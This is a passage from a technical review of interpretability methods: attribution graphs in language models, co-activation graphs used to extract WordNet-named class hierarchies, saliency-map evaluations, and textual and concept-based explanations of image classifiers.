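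They therefore multiply each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation:

TWERA(i, j) = V(i, j) · E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, a is a feature's activation, and E is the average over many tokens. The fraction is the average activation of i, weighting each token by the activation of j, so it is zero if the two features are never active together. For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking connections by TWERA instead of the virtual weight removed many unrelated concepts from the top of the list.

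TWERA has a similar weakness to Horta's graphs. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, and the score is zero despite the strong effect. TWERA can give a high score to a tiny virtual weight if both features are often active, so it still partly measures association. It also leaves out influence that passes through attention.

The graph algorithms from earlier sections could also be useful for studying attribution graphs. Neuronpedia lists a project in which Michael Kenney looks through attribution graphs for network motifs, which are small patterns of connections that recur in a graph. In the Dallas graph, "Texas" promotes "Austin" directly and also through "say Austin", which forms a well-known motif called the feedforward loop. If the same motifs recur across many prompts, researchers could describe what the graphs have in common without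 first matching their individual features.

### Are learned features the right nodes?

Features can be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders made the problem worse by splitting concepts into narrower features. Grouping features by hand gets around this for a single prompt, but makes it harder to compare prompts.

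A transcoder may also represent a computation differently from how the network performs it. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, the attribution graph shows one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But inhibiting the features for a number ending in 9 made it answer 91, when by the same reasoning the answer should have been 92. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. According to the joint post, transcoders can "shatter" such a structure into separate features for different combinations of digits. Ameisen and colleagues see the two accounts as complementary because their features resemble more and less precise versions of the same method, but they note that some features,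 such as one for numbers starting with 95, do not fit the rotation account.

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* raises a similar doubt about the older model GPT-2. The model was given a sentence about a war that began in 1711 and had to complete it with a later year. The transcoder found interpretable features that helped, but some were active only for starting years within a narrow range. The post says this is probably a result of how sparse transcoders are trained, so the graph may contain more separate rules than the network does.

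*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) challenges the need for learned features. It accepts that neurons tend to be less interpretable, but argues that circuits made of neurons can also be small, and reports results analogous to one of Lindsey and colleagues' case studies. Using neurons avoids the need for a second network and the errors it introduces. Ameisen and colleagues had found that both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than neurons on their measures of accuracy, sparsity and interpretability, although they also expected graphs of raw neurons to yield useful insights. The argument for neurons supports co-activation graphs, whose nodes are neurons, but it does not solve the problem of edges based on correlation, because the neuron circuits also depend on estimates of influence.

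Researchers also disagree on the best way to extract features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cites results on Gemma 2 2B in which transcoders did worse than sparse autoencoders at all six layers tested, but Mazur and colleagues found that transcoders did as well or slightly better in their image generator. According to the review, much of a model's behaviour can also be lost in making a circuit readable. The feature circuits that Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's full behaviour.

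Another solution is to train the language model itself to be easier to trace. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built weight-sparse transformers, in which most weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. A researcher can then follow the model's own connections without training a transcoder to imitate them. But this method requires training a new model, so it cannot be used to explain an existing one, such as Haiku or the clothing classifier.

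## Extracting a class hierarchy

The communities in the CIFAR-10 graph separate animals from vehicles, but a person has to name the groups, and the graph gives only one or two levels. Horta therefore developed a way to extract a whole hierarchy of classes and name its levels automatically. The names come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. In WordNet, a German shepherd is a kind of shepherd dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to "entity".

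*Semantic Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks by Taxonomy Extraction* (Horta, Sobczyk and colleagues, 2023) is a shorter account of the method, which they tested on classifiers for ImageNet and CIFAR-100. ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from WordNet. CIFAR-100 contains small images in 100 classes, which Horta linked to WordNet by hand. An ordinary classifier learns only the most specific labels, such as "German shepherd", not "dog". If an extracted hierarchy still groups the dogs together, the grouping could come from what the network learned or from the extraction method itself.

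### From a graph to a named tree

Horta adapted a method that Martel and Zouaq had designed for knowledge graphs. It has five steps:

1. Build the co-activation graph, again with a threshold of 0.3.
2. Turn every node into a vector, here a list of 128 or 256 numbers, so that nodes with similar surroundings in the graph get similar vectors. This is called a node embedding.
3. Keep the vectors of the output classes and discard the rest.
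4. Merge the classes into a tree by agglomerative clustering. Each class starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left.
5. Name the clusters with types from WordNet, and delete any cluster that has no name.

The hidden units matter only in step 2. Two classes with no edge between them can get similar vectors if they have edges to the same units.

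Horta used two embedding methods to see whether the choice affected the results. Node2Vec takes random walks through the graph and trains a small neural network to predict which nodes occur near each other on those walks. FastRP, short for fast random projection, compresses the table of edge weights into short vectors using random numbers. For the clustering, he tried five definitions of the distance between two clusters, such as the average distance between their members.

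To name the clusters, the method scores how well each cluster c fits each type t:

F(c, t) = 2N(c, t) / (N(c) + N(t))

N(c, t) is the number of classes of type t in the cluster, N(c) is the number of all classes in the cluster, and N(t) is the number of classes of type t in the whole dataset. Suppose a cluster contains two breeds of dog and two breeds of cat, and the dataset has no other animals. The scores for "dog" and "cat" are both 2 · 2/(4 + 2), or 0.67, because each type covers only half the cluster. The score for "animal" is 2 · 4/(4 + 4), or 1, so the cluster is named "animal".

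Sometimes two types fit the same cluster best. Horta therefore uses an assignment algorithm that gives each type its own cluster and optimizes the total score. There are more clusters than types, so every type gets a cluster, even if none fits it well.

A concept in WordNet can have several parents, so Horta removes duplicate paths to turn the hierarchy into a tree. He also removes any category with only one subcategory, since no classifier could distinguish the category from its subcategory.

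### Scoring the tree

Horta calls the agreement between the extracted tree and WordNet the network's semantic adequacy. He treats each tree as a set of statements of the form "X is a kind of Y" and calculates

F = 2 · (number of shared statements) / (statements in WordNet's tree + statements in the extracted tree)

The direct score counts only statements about a concept and its immediate parent. The transitive score also counts statements about more distant ancestors.

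For example, suppose the extracted tree puts both "German shepherd" and "shepherd dog" immediately under "dog". WordNet's tree has two direct statements about these three concepts, and the extracted tree gets one of them right, so the direct score is 0.5. For the transitive score, WordNet's tree has three statements, because it also implies that a German shepherd is a dog. The extracted tree has two, both correct, which gives 2 · 2/(3 + 2), or 0.8. The error lowers the transitive score less because the German shepherd is still under "dog".

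Both trees contain the same concepts, and each concept except the top one has exactly one parent. The direct score is therefore the share of concepts that have the right parent.

### Results

The table gives the best scores from the thesis. ResNet-18 is a smaller version of ResNet-152, and the hierarchy-aware networks are ResNets that also learned some of WordNet's broader categories.

| Dataset | Network | Direct, FastRP | Direct, Node2Vec | Transitive, FastRP | Transitive, Node2Vec |
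|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, untrained | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-100 | hierarchy-aware ResNet-18 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, untrained | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
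| ImageNet | hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The trained networks do much better than the untrained one. On ImageNet with Node2Vec, the direct score rises from 0.22 without training to 0.53 for the best network, and the transitive score from 0.03 to 0.46. Even so, nearly half the concepts in the best ImageNet tree have the wrong parent.

A network with random weights finds the right parent for more than a fifth of the concepts, probably because of the naming step. Horta keeps WordNet out of the training and clustering to avoid bias, but the naming step uses WordNet's lists of which classes belong to which type. For example, a bad tree might pair a beagle with a tabby and a poodle with a Siamese cat. "Dog" and "cat" fit both pairs equally well, with a score of 0.5, so the algorithm gives "dog" to one pair and "cat" to the other. If the beagle's pair becomes "dog",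 the beagle and the Siamese cat have the right parents. So do "dog" and "cat", which are both under "animal". The direct score is then 4/6, or 0.67, even though the tree never pairs two dogs or two cats.

In a large tree, a misplaced branch puts everything below it under the wrong ancestors, which may be why the untrained transitive scores are so much lower. They are the better baseline for this reason, but the CIFAR-100 score is uncertain because Horta and colleagues give 0.13 for the untrained network, while the thesis has 0.03 and 0.04. The trained networks score at least 0.24, which is higher than all three figures.

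Other work also provides good evidence that classifiers learn broad categories without labels for them. Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025), in *Hypernym Bias*, divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into artifacts, animals and others, and compared this with a random division into groups of the same sizes. They trained a ResNet-50 on the individual classes, then checked whether the class it predicted was in the right group. It was for 97.7% of images with the real groups and 87.6% with the random ones. Group accuracy reached 95% of its best value after 6 epochs (passes through the training data) with the real groups, but took 64 with the random ones.

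Before building the trees, Horta checked whether the similarity of two classes' vectors correlates with how close the classes are in WordNet and with how often the network confuses them.

| Dataset | Correlation with WordNet | Correlation with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 |
| ImageNet | 0.43 to 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.16 |

Horta takes the positive correlation with mistakes as a sign that the vectors capture the network's representation of the classes well, but on ImageNet the correlation is very weak and doesn't justify that conclusion. This may be partly because there are too few mistakes. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, so even if a network misclassified all 150,000 test images that Horta lists, about 70% of the pairs would have no mistakes. With so many ties, a rank correlation gives little information about the remaining pairs. The result doesn't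 refute the method, but it means that the network's behaviour gives the ImageNet trees little support. The published version omits this check.

A single score for the whole tree doesn't show which parts are right, so Horta also looks at the branch under "amphibian" for two ImageNet networks. The branch from the hierarchy-aware ResNet-152 has one wrong statement, while the one from VGG-16 has seven, including that a plant is a kind of amphibian.

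The naming step may explain why VGG-16 appears to confuse plants with frogs. Every type must get a cluster, so if the few plant classes in the data are scattered around the tree, "plant" will end up on whichever cluster is left. Alternatively, the network may associate amphibians with the leaves they sit on. A low F-score for "plant" on that cluster would point to the naming step, but Horta doesn't report the score. He also compares networks that differ in both architecture and training, on one branch out of many, so the example is more useful for illustrating the method than for ranking the networks.

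### Which network has the better hierarchy?

Horta wants semantic adequacy to help people choose between networks. He concludes from the scores that deeper networks have better hierarchies, as do networks that learned part of WordNet during training.

The scores in the table are the best from many combinations of embedding method, cluster distance and metric, which favours networks whose scores vary a lot. Horta therefore collected the scores from all the combinations, removed unusually low ones, and compared each pair of networks with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

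However, these scores all come from one trained network per architecture. Two embedding methods, five cluster distances and up to two metrics give at most 20 scores per network, all from the same weights. A small p-value means that one particular ResNet-18 beats one particular VGG-16 fairly consistently across settings, but it doesn't show that another ResNet-18 would beat another VGG-16. To show that, someone would have to train several networks of each kind from different random weights and treat each network as one data point.

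The evidence for depth as the cause is weak even if one accepts the test. ResNet-152 and VGG-16 did not differ significantly on either score on ImageNet, despite having 152 and 16 layers. The significant difference was on CIFAR-100, between networks with 18 and 16 layers. A more likely cause is some other feature of ResNets, such as the shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layers that follow.

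Horta left some layers out of his graphs, which further complicates the comparison. His graph for ResNet-152 contains only nine layers, all near the output, while his graph for VGG-16 contains eleven, from the first convolution to the last layer. In the ResNet-50 that Malashin and colleagues studied, the layers near the input matched WordNet less well than those near the output. A graph made only from late layers might therefore match WordNet better, whatever the architecture.

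### Hierarchy-aware networks

Horta built the hierarchy-aware networks by adding branches at intervals along a ResNet, following a design by Alsallakh and colleagues. Each branch has two fully connected layers and learns to sort images into groups from one level of WordNet. On ImageNet, the four branches learn 2, 5, 8 and 16 groups, while the main output learns the 1,000 classes. These networks score highest in the table, apart from one tie.

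Horta and colleagues see this as support for injecting knowledge into networks, the last phase of Mileo's neural-symbolic cycle. But the extracted tree is scored against the same hierarchy used in training, so a network that has learned WordNet's top levels should produce a tree that looks more like WordNet. The result is useful evidence that the extraction method can detect a known change to the network, but not that the network understands the images better.

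The training labels cover only the top of WordNet, so the lower levels are a fairer test. Most direct statements are about concepts below the 16 groups, and on ImageNet the hierarchy-aware network's direct scores were also significantly better. On CIFAR-100, only its transitive scores were significantly better. A direct score for the lower levels alone would show whether learning the broad groups improves the finer groups.

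The ResNet-152 comparison also lacks a control for extra training. The hierarchy-aware version is the ordinary pretrained network with the branches added and one more epoch of training. To separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of the extra training, Horta would have to train the ordinary network for another epoch too. On CIFAR-100 he trained both versions from scratch, but with different learning rates, which control how much the weights change at each step.

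### Is WordNet the right reference?

WordNet groups things by what they are rather than by their appearance, which is all an image classifier has as input. *NBDT* (2020), which turns classifiers into decision trees, gives the example of a bird. WordNet puts it closer to a cat than to a plane because birds and cats are animals, but in photographs a bird often looks more like a plane because both are in the sky. A tree that groups birds with planes might accurately describe a network and would still score lower on semantic adequacy.

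Some of WordNet's categories would also surprise most people. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) found that bubbles, traffic signs and traffic lights come under "sphere" and "sign", which WordNet treats as abstract concepts, so a score based on WordNet can penalize a network for treating a traffic light as a physical object. Horta's training hierarchy for ImageNet starts with the same split between "abstraction" and "physical entity".

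A high score is therefore good evidence that the tree resembles human categories, but not of its fidelity, or how closely it agrees with the network. A classifier with a more human-like hierarchy is also not necessarily a better one. Malashin and colleagues compared distances between classes in the top layers of their ResNet-50 with distances in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, reached about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. They connect the decline with neural collapse, a state late in training in which the classes' average features become equally far apart, leaving no hierarchy to extract. Two networks could therefore differ in semantic adequacy simply because one trained for longer.

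*Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in 13 models that process both images and text. Hierarchies extracted from the text encoders matched human taxonomies better, but the image encoders were better at telling classes apart.

They also measure how faithful the tree is to the model, separately from how closely it matches human categories. Their method averages the vectors of each class's examples, merges the classes into a tree, and gives each parent the average of its children's vectors. It then classifies an image by starting at the top of the tree and repeatedly moving to the child whose vector is closest to the image's. If this is nearly as accurate as the model's ordinary classification, the tree is a reasonable description of how the model separates the classes.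 Horta does not run a comparable test, and his trees would need one before anyone could use them to explain a network's decisions.

The parents' names also come from the model. Schwalbe and colleagues match each parent's vector to the closest WordNet entry, without looking up which classes belong to that parent. This can produce odd names. In one tree, bird and deer share a parent called "avifaunal", meaning "relating to bird life". But an odd name is information about the model, whereas Horta's naming step can hide a bad grouping behind a sensible name.

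### Simpler ways to get a tree

A class hierarchy can be extracted from a classifier's weights, without a co-activation graph. The last layer of a typical classifier has a list of weights for each class, and *NBDT* builds a hierarchy by clustering these lists, which requires no test images, threshold or node embedding. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) derives similarities between ImageNet classes from the final layers of ten pretrained models, and finds similar groupings in networks as different as ResNet-50 and an image Transformer. If the groupings are largely the same in every good classifier, semantic adequacy may not distinguish such networks very well.

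Other methods extract a class hierarchy without using the network's internal layers. *Computing Class Hierarchies from Classifiers* (2021) treats the classifier as a black box, and Alsallakh and colleagues had earlier used the confusion matrix. Horta and colleagues argue that their method has an advantage over the confusion matrix because it uses the internal layers and so could show what each layer contributes to the hierarchy. That would be an advantage, but they extract only one tree per graph and don't compare layers.

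Horta considered skipping the node vectors and applying hierarchical community detection directly to the graph, since turning nodes into vectors may lose information. He decided against it because many of the communities would contain only hidden units, which would make the hierarchy slower to compute and harder to read.

The most useful comparison would keep the naming and scoring steps fixed and change only the tree. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) builds three kinds of tree it could use: one from the average image vector of each class, one from a classifier's weights, and one from random vectors. Scoring these and a co-activation tree against WordNet would show how much the naming step adds by itself, and whether a tree built from hidden units scores better than one built from the last layer's weights.

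## Explaining one mistake in words or with a saliency map

A class hierarchy describes how a network arranges its classes in general, but it doesn't explain why the network got a particular image wrong. For that, researchers usually highlight parts of the image with a saliency map. Horta instead extends the co-activation graph to explain the mistake in words, for example by saying that the network took an albatross for a blue jay because of its blue colour.

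### How to compute a saliency map

The simplest saliency map shows a gradient. A classifier turns an image x into a score S for each class. The gradient ∂S/∂x contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The map is brightest where these numbers are largest. Software computes them all at once by working backwards through the network, as in training.

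*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the gradient with a two-input model, S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂) for any inputs. With weights of 3 and −1 and inputs of 0 and 5, the score is −5, and all of it comes from the second input. But the gradient is larger for the first input, because it measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives the contributions, 0 and −5. Integrated Gradients refines this product by averaging the gradient over a series of images that change gradually from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real one.

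Grad-CAM, another common method, starts from the feature maps of the last convolutional layer:

1. For each filter, average the gradient of the class score over all positions in its feature map. This gives the filter's weight for that class, αₖ.
2. Multiply each feature map Aₖ by its weight and add the results.
3. Set negative values to zero and enlarge the map to the size of the image.

Before enlargement, the map is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ). Suppose two filters have weights of 0.5 and −0.2 for "sandal". At the strap, their activations are 4 and 1, so the map marks it with a value of 0.5 · 4 − 0.2 · 1 = 1.8. In an empty corner, their activations are 0 and 3, so the sum is −0.6 and the map shows 0.

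The saliency map doesn't show whether the strap's colour, shape or texture mattered, as in Mileo's example of the dog's paw. It also doesn't show the path through the network, because step 2 adds all the filters together. A value of 1.8 could come from a filter for straps, a filter for buckles or both.

Grad-CAM's maps are coarse too. In the hand-sign classifier from *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), each cell of the map covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the map can show where the hand is but can't separate the fingers.

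According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), users rarely want to know only why the network predicted a class. Someone who sees a shirt labelled as a coat may ask why the network predicted "coat" rather than "shirt", or why it classified the shirt as outerwear at all, and these questions need different maps.

### Testing saliency maps

A map that highlights the right object looks convincing, but it might look the same if the network had learned nothing. An edge detector, which involves no network, produces pictures that closely resemble some saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues therefore proposed two tests in 2018, which use the same idea as the untrained baseline for communities:

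- **Random weights.** They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new maps with the original.
- **Random labels.** They trained a second network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of the properly trained network.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed as random weights replaced the learned ones. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several rounds, but the signs of the values changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. Grad-CAM's result also depends on the measure used, since by one measure of structural similarity, its maps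 for a large ImageNet classifier changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

Defenders of saliency maps questioned the tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, so that researchers knew which object determined the label. On these tasks, both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation marked the right object and produced different maps for a random network. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights. It also repeats the objection that the original tests ignored signs, but this is only partly right because Adebayo and colleagues reported rank correlations both with and without signs. These replies make failing a test weaker evidence against a method, and passing was never strong evidence for one because a map can depend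 on the weights and still mark the wrong region.

Recent evaluations test more directly whether the network relies on the marked region. In a deletion test, researchers remove patches of the image, starting with the most salient, and record how fast the network's confidence falls. They report the area under the confidence curve, and a smaller area is better. An insertion test restores the patches in the same order, so a larger area is better.

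Grad-CAM did very well on the hand-sign classifier. Over 200 images, its deletion score was 0.081, compared with 0.211 for removing pixels at random, and its insertion score was 0.888, compared with 0.605. Its maps also became nearly uniform when the researchers randomised the last part of the network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* therefore gives good evidence that this network relies on the regions Grad-CAM marks. But a hand sign is an easy case because nearly all the evidence is in one place.

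Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) found in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that the result depends on how one removes a patch. They tested seven saliency methods on a Transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. To remove patches, they painted them black or white, filled them with the scan's lowest intensity, or used attention masking, which stops the Transformer from using a patch. The table gives deletion scores for some of the saliency methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines gradients with the attention patterns of all layers, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging in step 1.

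| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method clearly beat random removal, probably because the altered scans looked so unlike real ones that the model's confidence collapsed whatever the order of removal. With attention masking, the differences were large. The same two methods ranked highest under all four kinds of removal, so the top of the ranking is more stable than Poolpol and colleagues' warnings suggest. But a researcher who tried only black patches might have concluded that the maps were worthless.

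The network classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly. A map can still be faithful to a weak network, but the ranking of the methods may not hold for a more accurate one. Most of the methods that explain a specific class highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan even though their scores differed widely, so looking plausible is not evidence that a map is faithful.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which promotes models designed to be interpretable, makes a more general criticism. It argues that an explanation must predict the effect of changing the input, and that the change must be of a kind found in the training data. Gradients fail the first condition because the effect of a tiny change to a pixel may reveal little about the effect of removing a whole region. Methods that remove regions fail the second if the result looks unlike any training image, as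 happens with the black patches. Attention masking avoids this problem only if the model was trained on images with missing patches.

Measures of faithfulness can also disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks whether the scores of all parts add up to the change in the model's output. Some methods pass this check by construction, so passing it doesn't indicate whether they would do well in a deletion test.

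Even a good deletion score doesn't show how the network reached its answer. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines cases in which removing part of the image changes the path the computation takes through the network. The network may then give the same answer for a different reason, and a test that checks only the answer would miss the change.

Studies with people also give mixed results. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants learned to predict a classifier's decisions, and those who saw an uninformative saliency map did worse than those who saw no explanation. *LLEXICORP* (2025) tried to make maps easier to interpret by naming the concept each one showed, but participants agreed with only 61% of the highlighted areas. When they agreed with both the visual pattern and the area, they found the explanation useful 89% of the time.

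### An albatross mistaken for a blue jay

Horta explains mistakes with sentences instead of maps. He used a VGG-16 network that classifies bird photographs from the CUB200 dataset with 86% accuracy. The dataset has 11,788 images of 200 species. The network learned only from the images and species names, but people had also annotated each image with attributes. Horta used five: bill shape, primary colour, and the colours of the underparts, upperparts and nape. He and Mileo also published the method in *Generating Local Textual Explanations for CNNs*.

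The method adds three kinds of nodes to the co-activation graph:

1. **Images.** Each image has an edge to its correct class, an edge to the class the network chose, and an edge to every hidden unit that was unusually active on it. Horta compares each activation with the unit's average, much as Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did, but keeps only the high activations.
2. **Species.** Each output class has an edge to the matching species in WhatBird, a database about birds.
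3. **Attributes.** Species have edges to their attributes according to WhatBird, and training images have edges to the attributes that people gave them.

A new image has no edges to attributes, so Horta uses link prediction, which estimates the missing edges of a graph from the existing ones. He first removes the classes and species from the graph, leaving only images, hidden units and attributes. A random walk can then go from the new image to its active units, then to training images that activate the same units, and finally to those images' attributes.

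He scores the attributes with Personalised PageRank, a version of PageRank in which every random jump returns to the new image. An attribute scores highly if the walk often reaches it from that image. Common attributes would win too often, since 1,443 of the birds are mainly brown and only 27 are mainly pink. Horta therefore divides by ordinary PageRank:

Link(i, a) = Personalised PageRank(i, a) / PageRank(a)

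For example, suppose the personalised scores are 0.006 for "brown" and 0.004 for "blue", and the ordinary scores are 0.03 and 0.01. The ratios of personalised to ordinary scores are 0.2 and 0.4, so the method predicts "blue".

To explain a mistake, the method lists the attributes that differ between the correct species and the wrong one. For each, it predicts which of the two values the image has, and keeps the attribute if the prediction matches the wrong species. In one photograph, the network took a black-footed albatross for a blue jay:

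| Attribute | Albatross | Blue jay | Predicted for the image | Part of the explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill shape | hooked seabird | all-purpose | hooked seabird | no |
| Primary colour | brown | blue | blue | yes |
| Underparts | brown | white | white | yes |
| Upperparts | brown | blue | blue | yes |
| Nape | brown | blue | brown | no |

The method then fills in two sentence templates. The first is a factual explanation of the error, which is that the network identified the primary colour and upperparts as blue and the underparts as white, whereas an albatross would be brown in all three. The second is a counterfactual explanation, which is that the network would more likely have chosen the right answer, albatross, if all three had been brown.

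Horta notes that the blue and white are visible in the photograph. That makes the explanation plausible, but a person could have written it from the picture and a bird guide alone. The method doesn't check whether the network used the colour. The image may share active units with photographs of blue birds even if those units had little effect on the answer.

The explanation is also limited to the five attributes. If the network had relied on the branches behind the bird, the method would still have attributed the mistake to the bird's colours or bill. Networks do sometimes rely on backgrounds. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, cite a model that identified plant images with 49% accuracy from eight background pixels, where guessing would give 2.6%.

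### How reliable are the explanations?

Horta tested the link prediction on images whose attributes people had recorded. From each pair of values, such as pink and white, the method had to choose the correct one, so guessing would be right half the time.

| Attribute | Average accuracy | Easiest pair | Hardest pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary colour | 81.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Underparts | 83.4% | pink and white, 99% | purple and pink, 45% |
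| Upperparts | 82.5% | purple and black, 99% | purple and pink, 55% |
| Nape | 81.5% | not reported | not reported |
| Bill shape | 77.4% | hooked and all-purpose, 95% | curved and hooked, 58% |

The averages are well above chance, so the active units carry information about the attributes, but this doesn't show that any unit represents colour. Birds of one species usually share their colours, and their photographs probably activate many of the same units. The method could therefore predict brown because the image resembles those of other albatrosses. Predicting the attributes of species left out of the training images would test this.

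The hardest colour pair involves rare colours, so its score may rest on very few images. But accuracy was also only 66% for telling grey from black, on both underparts and upperparts. For the explanations in the main text, Horta used only pairs with an accuracy above 80%. At 80%, an explanation with three attributes would have all three right about half the time if the errors were independent.

The accuracy also covers test images in general, while the method explains only mistakes. The units may behave less typically on images the network gets wrong, so the accuracy could be lower there.

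A deeper problem is that the method provides no way to distinguish a failed link prediction from a discovery about how the network represented the image. If the graph predicts blue for a bird that people annotated as brown, the accuracy test counts the prediction as a failure, but in an explanation the same prediction is treated as a discovery.

Horta checked the explanations by eye, on two randomly selected mistakes and eight more in an appendix. In the second example, the network mistook a black tern for an elegant tern, and the explanation attributed the mistake to white underparts and a white primary colour. The bird does look mostly white. Other explanations were hard to check, because an all-purpose bill is difficult to tell from a dagger-shaped one in a photograph. The explanations also don't measure how much each attribute contributed.

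Horta and colleagues tried to test the counterfactuals by using generative adversarial networks to alter attributes in the images, such as a bird's colour, and running the edited images through the classifier. The edits affected the mistakes less than they had expected. Horta suspects this was because the edited images had poor resolution and it was difficult to change several attributes at once. That may be right, but the effect would also be weak if the attributes were not the main cause of the mistakes.

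Ablation would not require editing images. A researcher could switch off the units that connect the albatross photograph to "blue" and see whether the answer changes to "albatross", then repeat the test with the same number of other active units. A separate study would have to test whether the sentences help people. *ConEx* (2026), which makes saliency maps for individual concepts, offers a possible design in which participants see a highlighted concept in an image and choose the best match from five candidates.

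### Giving hidden units names

In Horta's extended graph, images and species have attributes, but the hidden units have no names. Network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names units using images in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. It keeps only the strongest part of a unit's activation map and measures how well that region overlaps with each outlined concept. A common measure is the area of the overlap divided by the total area the two regions cover. If a unit's region covers 100 pixels, a wheel covers 80, and they share 60, the score is 60/120, or 0.5. The unit gets the name of the concept with the highest score.

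A later version of the method allows logical combinations of concepts and found some polysemantic units, for which a single name would be misleading. Dalal and colleagues point out that few agricultural datasets have the detailed outlines that dissection needs. The names can also change with the test images and the list of available concepts.

Other work connects the names to each other. Massidda and Bacciu align parts of a network with an ontology, a formal description of concepts and the relations between them. They can then retrieve subgraphs whose members are connected in the network and related in meaning. Santos and Mileo (2024) look for relations between a network's learned concepts in a commonsense knowledge graph.

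Concept induction needs less detailed annotation than dissection. It takes a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples and an ontology, and searches for a logical description that fits the positives and excludes the negatives. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, applied it to a network that recognises ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. They studied the 64 neurons of one fully connected layer as follows:

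1. Run 1,370 images through the network. For each neuron, the positive examples are images that produce at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negative ones are those that produce at most 20%.
2. Link the objects in each image to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes from Wikipedia. This requires a list of objects but no outlines.
3. Search for the class, or combination of classes, that best separates the two sets.
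4. Collect new images by searching Google for the resulting label, and confirm the label if at least 80% of them activate the neuron.
5. Use a separate set of new images to test whether the neuron's activations are higher for its label than for other labels.

The search in step 3 maximises coverage, the share of examples that the description classifies correctly. With 10 positive and 90 negative images, a description that fits none of them would still score 0.9. High coverage alone therefore means little, and the tests on new images are essential.

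The method proposed the name "crosswalk" for one neuron. The neuron was activated by 165 of 186 new images of crosswalks (88.7%) and by 28.9% of images for other labels. This confirms an association, but the name is much too narrow. If one image in twenty showed a crosswalk, only about one in seven of the images that activated the neuron would show one. Dalal and colleagues suggest that other road elements may also activate the neuron.

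The paper compares concept induction with two alternatives. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to choose a label from 20,000 common English words. GPT-4, a language model, describes what distinguishes the positive images from the negative ones, based on lists of the objects in each.

| Method | Neurons with a confirmed label | Neurons that passed the second test | Distinct labels that passed |
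|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 | 12 |

Concept induction found the most distinct labels, but GPT-4 named more neurons. Concept induction left 44 of the 64 neurons without a confirmed label.

Dalal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to detect each proposed concept from the whole layer's activations. The linear classifiers averaged 91.5% accuracy for concept induction and 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect. Concept induction's average rose to 96.0% when they kept only the best 22 of its 69 concepts, but they unfairly compared these with all 22 from CLIP-Dissect. The clearer advantage of concept induction is that people can follow its reasoning, whereas both alternatives rely on another opaque network.

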